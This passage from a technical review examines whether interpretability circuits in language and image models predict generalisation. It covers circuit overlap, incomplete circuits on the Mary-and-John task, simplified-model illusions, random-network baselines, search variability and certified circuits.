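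The stability of a task is the average rank correlation between these importances over pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, Sun uses the division with the lowest average.

Sun first tested addition in Gemma-2-2b, which has about 79,000 such connections. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. The model used noticeably different circuits when the first number was longer than when the second was. A model that used the fact that a + b equals b + a would not need two circuits, so Sun expected accuracy to depend on the order of the numbers. Accuracy differed by more than 20 per cent between the two orders for some pairs of lengths, and was usually higher when the longer number came first.

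Among subtasks with similar circuits, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers grew longer, and a simple curve fitted this decline almost perfectly. But the curve had three adjustable parameters and each group had only about eight subtasks, so a good fit is not very surprising.

The second test shows why stability alone can't predict failure. Sun gave phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, logical expressions with and without brackets. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, brackets don't change the answer. But the model used different circuits for the two versions, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40 per cent. If an expression contains both "not" and "and", brackets can change the answer. For example, "(not False) and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

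A change of circuit therefore accompanied failure in one case and success in the other. To know which to expect, Sun had to know whether the two kinds of expression should be solved by the same method. This is easy to determine for logic, but for a task such as giving legal advice, it may be unclear which questions a model should treat alike.

In the last test, Sun asked two larger models to judge statements about sports. Asking them to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and the stability of their circuits. However, Sun divided the statements into groups at random, so the test measures how much the circuits vary between samples of the same data. This makes it weak evidence about new kinds of question.

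Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, define generalisation by how stable a network's internal decision patterns remain between training and test data. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, measure how consistently a network's intermediate representations respond when one part of an input changes. They prove that if this consistency is high on the training data, the network's accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts can fall only a limited amount below its accuracy on ordinary new data.

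Another group of studies explains generalisation by interactions between parts of the input, without looking at the network's components. For two image regions A and B, the interaction is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), where v is the network's score for the right class when only those regions are visible. A positive value might mean that red feathers and a long beak together suggest a flamingo more strongly than their separate effects would. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) finds that such interactions, called ANDs because they need all their parts, carry over from training data to test data better when they involve few parts of the input than when they involve many. *Technical Report* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds ORs, which need only one of the parts, and counts an interaction as generalising if a second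 network, trained on the test data, has it too. It finds that early in training networks mostly learn simple interactions that generalise, and later they learn more complex ones that generalise less well. This may explain why a network starts to overfit, but the method can't predict failures on data that hasn't been collected yet, because it requires training a network on the test data.

### The same components or the same connections?

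De Varda and colleagues define circuits as sets of neurons, without including the connections between them. They can tell that two formats engage the same neurons but not what those neurons compute, which they list as a limitation. Their predictions therefore depend only on which components a model uses, which supports the per-component approach.

Within one model, however, sharing neurons also means sharing some connections, because the weights between two neurons are the same for every input. The information that attention heads bring to those neurons from earlier positions can still differ. For the Spanish words for 44 and 22, attention heads might bring garbled information to the right neurons, and loading would not show where the problem arose.

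The overlap between circuits also depends on what counts as a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six different tasks. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, one method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 in the Gemma-2 models, and the circuits for Boolean logic and the Mary-and-John task were identical. When the components were neurons, the average overlap between tasks never exceeded 0.12. De Varda's figures for the same sums in Spanish and Italian are below 0.12, although the two studies selected their circuits differently. An overlap of 0.07 is therefore not enough by itself to show whether two circuits are related.

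Different components can also do the same job. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models keep track of which objects are in which boxes. The models use largely different attention heads to link an object to its box depending on whether the text describes the box's contents or says that someone put the object in. Patching activations between the two sets of heads suggested that they have a similar function. Someone who relied on overlap would have expected one skill not to carry over to the other.

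A more direct test is to take the circuit for one task and measure how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on another. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) does this for sums written in symbols and sums written in words. It runs this test as well as measuring the share of connections that the circuits have in common, because a circuit can support a second task even if the overlap is small.

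Sun's measure and the Circuit Alignment Score both use connections. Sun removes connections one at a time, so those that can substitute for each other may appear unimportant. Sun also doesn't compare the measure with a version that ranks components instead. The graph kernels in the Circuit Alignment Score use the importance of each neuron and the strength of each connection. If they use no other information about the neurons, two circuits made of entirely different neurons could count as identical, which is almost the opposite of de Varda's approach.

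Banerjee and colleagues come closest to testing whether the connections matter. They kept the number of neurons the same and changed how strong a connection had to be to count. Their score's rank correlation with accuracy on new domains was 0.79 with 18 connections, 0.88 with 83 and 0.82 with 194. The choice of connections therefore affects the prediction, but even with 18 the score was a better predictor than ordinary accuracy, and they did not report a result with none.

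## Do circuits found on one set of inputs hold on another?

Comparing circuits to predict failures, as de Varda and Banerjee did, takes for granted that each circuit is a fair account of what the model does. But researchers find a circuit on a particular set of inputs, and their account can fail on others. This can happen in three ways:

- **The model changes its method.** The circuit is right for the original inputs, but the model handles the new ones differently, as when attention heads in the bracket models switched roles on unfamiliar strings.
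- **The circuit is incomplete.** The model uses the same method throughout, but the researcher missed a part of it that hardly mattered on the original inputs.
- **The structure was never there.** The search would have produced a plausible explanation of almost any network.

If a model fails on new inputs in exactly the way its circuit implies, the explanation has generalised well even though the model has not.

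### A prompt the circuit should not be able to solve

The researchers who found the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small summarised it as a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithm on a longer version of the usual prompt, which adds that "Mary was happy" before John gives someone a drink. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm discards both, leaving no name to output. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89 per cent of the time. A third mention of Mary should make the algorithm favour "John", because it suppresses the most repeated name, but on average the model still preferred "Mary".

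The table shows how far "Mary" was ahead of "John":

| Mentions of Mary | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the altered prompts, the original circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain, because of how the circuit was tested. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. In the original circuit, only the second "John" was connected to the heads that detect repeated names. Those heads never received the repeated "Mary", so the circuit always discarded "John". In the whole model, those heads receive both names, and some of them attend about equally to each.

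When the team searched again on the altered prompts, they found the same 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 connections, and the new circuits added 10 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. This is good evidence that the model had not switched to other components. The original circuit was incomplete because the missing connections had no effect when "Mary" appeared only once.

The list of heads therefore generalised better than the algorithm inferred from it. How the model chooses between two repeated names is still partly unexplained. One head mostly attends to the name that came first, and the model did better when Mary came first. The three-step algorithm does not depend on the names' order, so it gave no reason to expect this.

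### Mistakes that circuits leave out

The circuit is also incomplete on ordinary prompts. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in about 0.9 per cent of them (884 of 100,000). *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. It compares the circuit found by hand with three found by automated methods. ACDC removes each connection in turn if doing so hardly changes the output, EAP-IG ranks connections using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which to keep.

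| Circuit | Size | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-found circuit recovers 96 per cent of the model's performance on the usual measure, the average lead of the right name. It gives the same answer as the model on 98.8 per cent of all prompts, but a rule that always gave the right name would do so on 99.1 per cent. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a circuit captures how this model produces its answers.

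The rarity of errors in this task can't fully explain why circuits reproduce them poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B on multiple-choice science questions, where 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. A circuit with 1 per cent of the model's connections matched 80.3 per cent of its right answers and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. In a separate experiment on the Mary-and-John task, they gave errors half the total weight during the ACDC search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

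Part of the gap between right answers and errors arises because models are often nearly undecided when they are wrong, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. A circuit for Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0 per cent of the model's right answers to the harder science questions and 54.9 per cent of its errors. Among right answers on which the model was as nearly undecided as on its errors, the circuit matched only 46.7 per cent, so the gap disappeared. On the Mary-and-John task, a gap remained after the same adjustment. On a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, one EAP-IG circuit matched errors slightly more often than right answers (69.4 against 65.6 per cent).

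The team then looked for what the hand-found Mary-and-John circuit lacked. They restored the outputs of omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and position, choosing those that best reproduced the model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on errors and fell by only 0.4 points on right answers. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3 per cent agreement on errors, and shifting the scores towards the repeated name reached 20.4 per cent.

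Some of the restored heads read the object being given. In prompts containing a phrase like "gave a bone to", the team replaced the information these heads took from "bone" with what they would have taken from "snack". This corrected the name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. Information about the object affects the heads that suppress the repeated name, which in turn affect which name later heads copy. The three-step algorithm does not include the object, so it implies that "bone" and "snack" should give the same result.

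This is a compositional explanation of particular errors, but the team needed known errors to find it. They tested the larger circuit on new prompts from the same templates, so it is unclear whether the circuit would predict errors in other kinds of sentences.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers also simplify models deliberately, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which a model's activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such simplifications still match the original model on new data. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They simplified only the second attention layer, which finds the most recent unclosed bracket.

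Simplifying models by keeping only four dimensions of their queries and keys left nearly all their predictions unchanged on familiar patterns of brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original models were still almost perfect, but the simplified ones often gave different answers. Anyone who had studied only the simplified versions would have expected the original models to generalise worse than they did.

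Another simplification had the opposite effect. The team made the layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified models matched the originals on every test except the one with strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the originals were right about 75 per cent of the time, and the simplified models did slightly better. So a simplified model can match the original on several kinds of new data and still differ from it on another.

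The strongest directions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That is often enough for familiar strings, but the original model also uses weaker directions for unfamiliar ones. Discarding directions that explain little of the variation in activations can therefore remove information the model needs to generalise.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but the match was no worse on more deeply nested Java. The gaps were largest in tasks that need precise copying. When the team simplified one head, which appeared to be an induction head, 75 per cent of predictions of repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61 per cent did in the other languages. The models were small, and the team simplified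 one component at a time, so they could not measure how such errors add up over a whole circuit.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. It tested so many regions that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. It cites work in which sparse autoencoders, probes and circuit searches all gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though those networks had no learned mechanism to find.

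The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare the results:

p = (1 + random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + all random copies)

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none matches the trained network and about 0.08 if seven do. The second result would not be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model from Google. The probes use BERT's activations to predict whether a film review is positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on randomised copies of BERT. Random layers scramble information about the words without destroying it, so a probe can still learn to separate reviews that contain "awful" from those that do not. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that BERT itself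 computes the sentiment.

The test can also support a finding. In Pythia-160M, a probe could partly recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The tokens' starting vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and this fell to about 38 per cent after random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned some geography beyond what its starting vectors contained.

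Random copies help with false discoveries, but a deeper problem, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is that several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well. In its example, two nodes, A and B, both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit that keeps only A always gives the right output, and so does one that keeps only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

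A researcher can rule out the circuit with only B by setting A to 1 while X is 0, because the network then outputs 1 but that circuit still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Choosing the wrong circuit can lead to wrong predictions about generalisation. If A stopped copying X on some new kind of input, the circuit with only A would predict a failure, but the network would still answer correctly because of B. In a large network with backup components, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and the paper leaves this as an open problem.

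The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation their evidence allows, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of picking one. Comparing a network with random copies takes little compute and is worth doing, but an explanation can pass that test and still be incomplete.

### Different circuits for the same mechanism

If many circuits fit equally well, two searches may return different ones even though the model does the same thing both times. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the words in a task without changing the task. Each prompt lists five words, a target word and ten unrelated words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The team ran ACDC three times for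 each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, where 1 would mean identical connections. Circuits from separate runs on the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the difference between bands came from the search. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

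The team then checked whether the differences mattered:

- **Adding connections.** They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those they classed as specific to one band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the other bands got between 81 and 97 per cent of the benefit.
- **Keeping the shared part.** Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.
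- **Swapping activations.** They replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

These results would mean little if the tests could not detect a real change of mechanism. To check that they could, the team trained small transformers on prompts whose first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. The tests detected the change between the two rules. In six of these models, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not answering from the table, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

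Makou and colleagues attribute the variety of circuits to redundancy. If either of two routes is enough, ACDC can remove one, and which one it removes depends on small differences in the data. They recommend running a search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Repeating the main tests on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

Low overlap between two circuits is therefore not enough to show that a model uses two mechanisms. This makes de Varda's results, where circuits for sums in digits and in Italian words had little in common, weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. Those circuits may still use different mechanisms, because switching from digits to Italian is a much bigger change than changing how common the words are, and most of the models failed at the Italian sums.

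A shared mechanism does not mean that any one circuit will hold on new inputs. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands of words were right on 92.1 per cent of prompts with more common words, but circuits found on the more common bands were right on only 71.7 per cent of prompts with rarer words. The latter circuits were smaller and had probably lost connections needed for rare words.

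### What a certificate guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build repeated searching into a method with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Take a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and delete each one with a probability of 0.6.
2. Search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.
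4. Keep a component if it is selected more than 95 per cent of the time, allowing for sampling error. Reject it if it is left out more than 95 per cent of the time.
5. Make no decision about the rest, and leave them out of the circuit.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument. Suppose someone adds one photograph to the set. In 60 per cent of the samples the method deletes it again, so it can't affect the search. At worst, it makes the search drop a component in the other 40 per cent. A component with a 95 per cent share would then still have at least 55 per cent, which is a majority. For r changes, the component keeps its majority as long as

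r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)

where τ is the required share and p the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced photograph. Deleting 99 per cent of the examples each time would extend it to 59 changes, but would leave far fewer examples for each search.

Anani and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the decision about a certified component is guaranteed to stay the same, but the formula doesn't support this. Suppose a search always selects a neuron unless a particular new photograph is present. Adding that photograph lowers the share of searches that select the neuron from 100 to 60 per cent. Most searches still select it, but repeating the procedure with the 95 per cent threshold would leave it out.

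Even the stronger guarantee would cover only small changes to the examples used in the search, not new kinds of input. It also would not show that the circuit is how the model works, since a search that always returned the same arbitrary neurons would pass perfectly. If every photograph of a fish included fingers, so would nearly every sample, and the method could easily certify neurons that detect fingers as part of the fish circuit. The method is better at removing cues that appear in only some of the examples. For digital watches, it left out neurons that respond mainly to hands and wrists.

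Whether certified circuits hold on shifted data is therefore a question for experiments. The team found circuits for 100 classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, using ordinary photographs from the ImageNet dataset. They then switched off everything outside each circuit and measured accuracy on pictures of its class. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes, and the share of the network's channels kept at that size:

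| Test pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Share kept (ordinary → certified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.700 → 0.336 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and similar damage) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.700 → 0.416 |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and settings) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.400 → 0.269 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.400 → 0.342 |

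The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones in every comparison. On GPT-2 small, certification also reduced the size of the circuit for the Mary-and-John task by 58 per cent without lowering its accuracy. When the team repeated the search on shifted images, certified circuits usually changed less than ordinary ones.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the team tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 1. Removing the channels that support other classes makes a high score easier to reach, which may be why the circuits scored higher than the whole network.

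On ImageNet-A, the whole network classified about 7 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the certified circuits about 94 per cent. So on at least 87 per cent of the pictures, the circuit was right and the network was wrong. This is a success if the aim is to isolate the parts of a network that respond to crocodiles. But the circuits wrongly predict what the network will do with most of these pictures, so they would fail by the standard that Zhang and colleagues propose.
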